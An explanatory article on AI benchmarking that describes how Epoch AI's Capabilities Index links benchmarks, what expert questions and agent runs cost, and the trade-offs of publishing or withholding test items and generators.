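Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links benchmarks through the models they have in common. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 connects the two models. The index can therefore compare models from different years even if no single benchmark could separate all of them. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The current version of the index uses 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models.

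According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index applies the item-response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, and gives each benchmark a slope in place of an item's discrimination. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near that difficulty, while WeirdML stays informative over a wider range.

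Epoch AI also has to adjust the scores before combining them into the index. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says that 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum, and a score of 30% counts as about 53%. If a model has taken both the original and the newer version, only the newer result counts.

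An index value can still be misleading. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so an old model's value can change even though nobody has retested it. The index uses a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so one value may combine cheap runs with expensive ones. For 14 of the 59 benchmarks, the scores come from the developers.

Linking benchmarks also requires enough overlap between them. Anthropic's version of the index uses many internal benchmarks, but these have too few links to the public data for its values to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Overlap doesn't help when scores are near the ceiling. A model gets a value only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%, so the index still needs tests that the best models haven't mastered.

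*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ability scores instead of one. This better describes models that are stronger in some areas than others, but it no longer provides one obvious ranking.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, combines 452 benchmarks by treating each as a series of head-to-head contests between models. A benchmark gets more weight if it separates the top models, has scores for many models and is still used to test recent ones. Saturated benchmarks therefore lose weight automatically, but a good new generator would also get little weight at first because few models would have been tested on it. The weights also change over time, which makes these ratings better suited to choosing among current models than to measuring progress over several years.

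### What testing costs

Expert questions are expensive to write. Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool, or $200 for each of its 2,500 final questions, before the cost of organising and checking them. FrontierMath probably cost more per problem. A LessWrong commenter, flying buttress, used job adverts to estimate payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem and a total of $400,000 to $2 million. This rough guess assumed about 1,000 problems, nearly three times the actual number. Epoch AI later had to correct or remove 147 problems, which shows that checking adds to the cost.

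A generator's main cost is programmers' time, which is harder to put in dollars. Programmers have to write and check the generator, a solver and a scoring program. After that, each new instance costs almost nothing to produce. Setting difficulty by measured performance adds the cost of testing. Choi and colleagues tuned 51 levels with 100 puzzles each, so one round of testing every level takes 5,100 answers from the reference model, and most levels probably needed several rounds.

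Running the test can cost more than making the items, especially with agents that take many steps. Alderete and colleagues spent about $807 on the 1,085 blicket episodes in their main series, or $0.74 each. Their whole programme of 2,541 episodes cost about $1,950. The price per episode ranged from $0.17 with three objects and a limit of 20 moves to $3.16 with five objects, 100 moves and full monitoring. Distinguishing a model that solves 95% of eligible episodes from one that solves 98% takes 600 eligible episodes per model, which requires running about 700. At the average price, that would cost roughly $500 per model.

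More realistic tasks cost more to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that include images, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models. At these prices, re-running dozens of old models to link two versions of a benchmark is expensive.

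Published costs aren't always reliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that a 50-task run listed at $489.29 should have been listed at $41.76. The difference came from how the leaderboard counted reused prompt text, which providers bill at a lower rate.

Prices also fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, although the highest scores often require more expensive models. A fixed test therefore gets cheaper to run at the same level of performance, but harder instances can use up the saving. For example, adding three disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the answer about eight times as long, which roughly cancels a year's fall in price.

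### Publishing seeds and generators

Publishing a generator with its settings and seeds lets outsiders recreate a test and look for faults, as Sileo and colleagues did with Reasoning Gym's public code. Developers can also use the same code to train their models, which makes the models' scores harder to interpret.

Recreating a benchmark's items isn't enough to reproduce its scores, because a model may answer differently each time and its developer may withdraw it. Alderete and colleagues plan to release their episode records and analysis scripts along with the benchmark, so others could check the results without paying for new runs.

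FrontierMath shows the opposite choice, with only 12 of its problems public. This protects the rest from most developers but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see all of them and their solutions except a held-out set. Epoch AI can't show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

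With a generator, the designer can publish the code but keep the current version's seeds private until the next version replaces it. Outsiders can then inspect the method immediately and the exact items later, though developers can still practise on similar problems.

| | Fixed test set | Renewed test set | Parameterised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Direct until someone corrects the items | Needs anchors or re-run models | Direct with frozen settings and seeds; otherwise needs overlapping levels |
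| Headroom | Runs out as models master the items | Grows only if new items are harder or more varied | Easy to add, but harder settings may not separate models |
| Realism | Can cover expert and practical work | Can cover expert and practical work | Mostly limited to answers a program can check |
| Exposure | Grows over time unless items stay private | Low for new items | Low for new instances, high for a public generator |
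| Cost | Writing and checking, mostly once | Writing and checking for every update | Programming and tuning first, then longer runs at harder settings |
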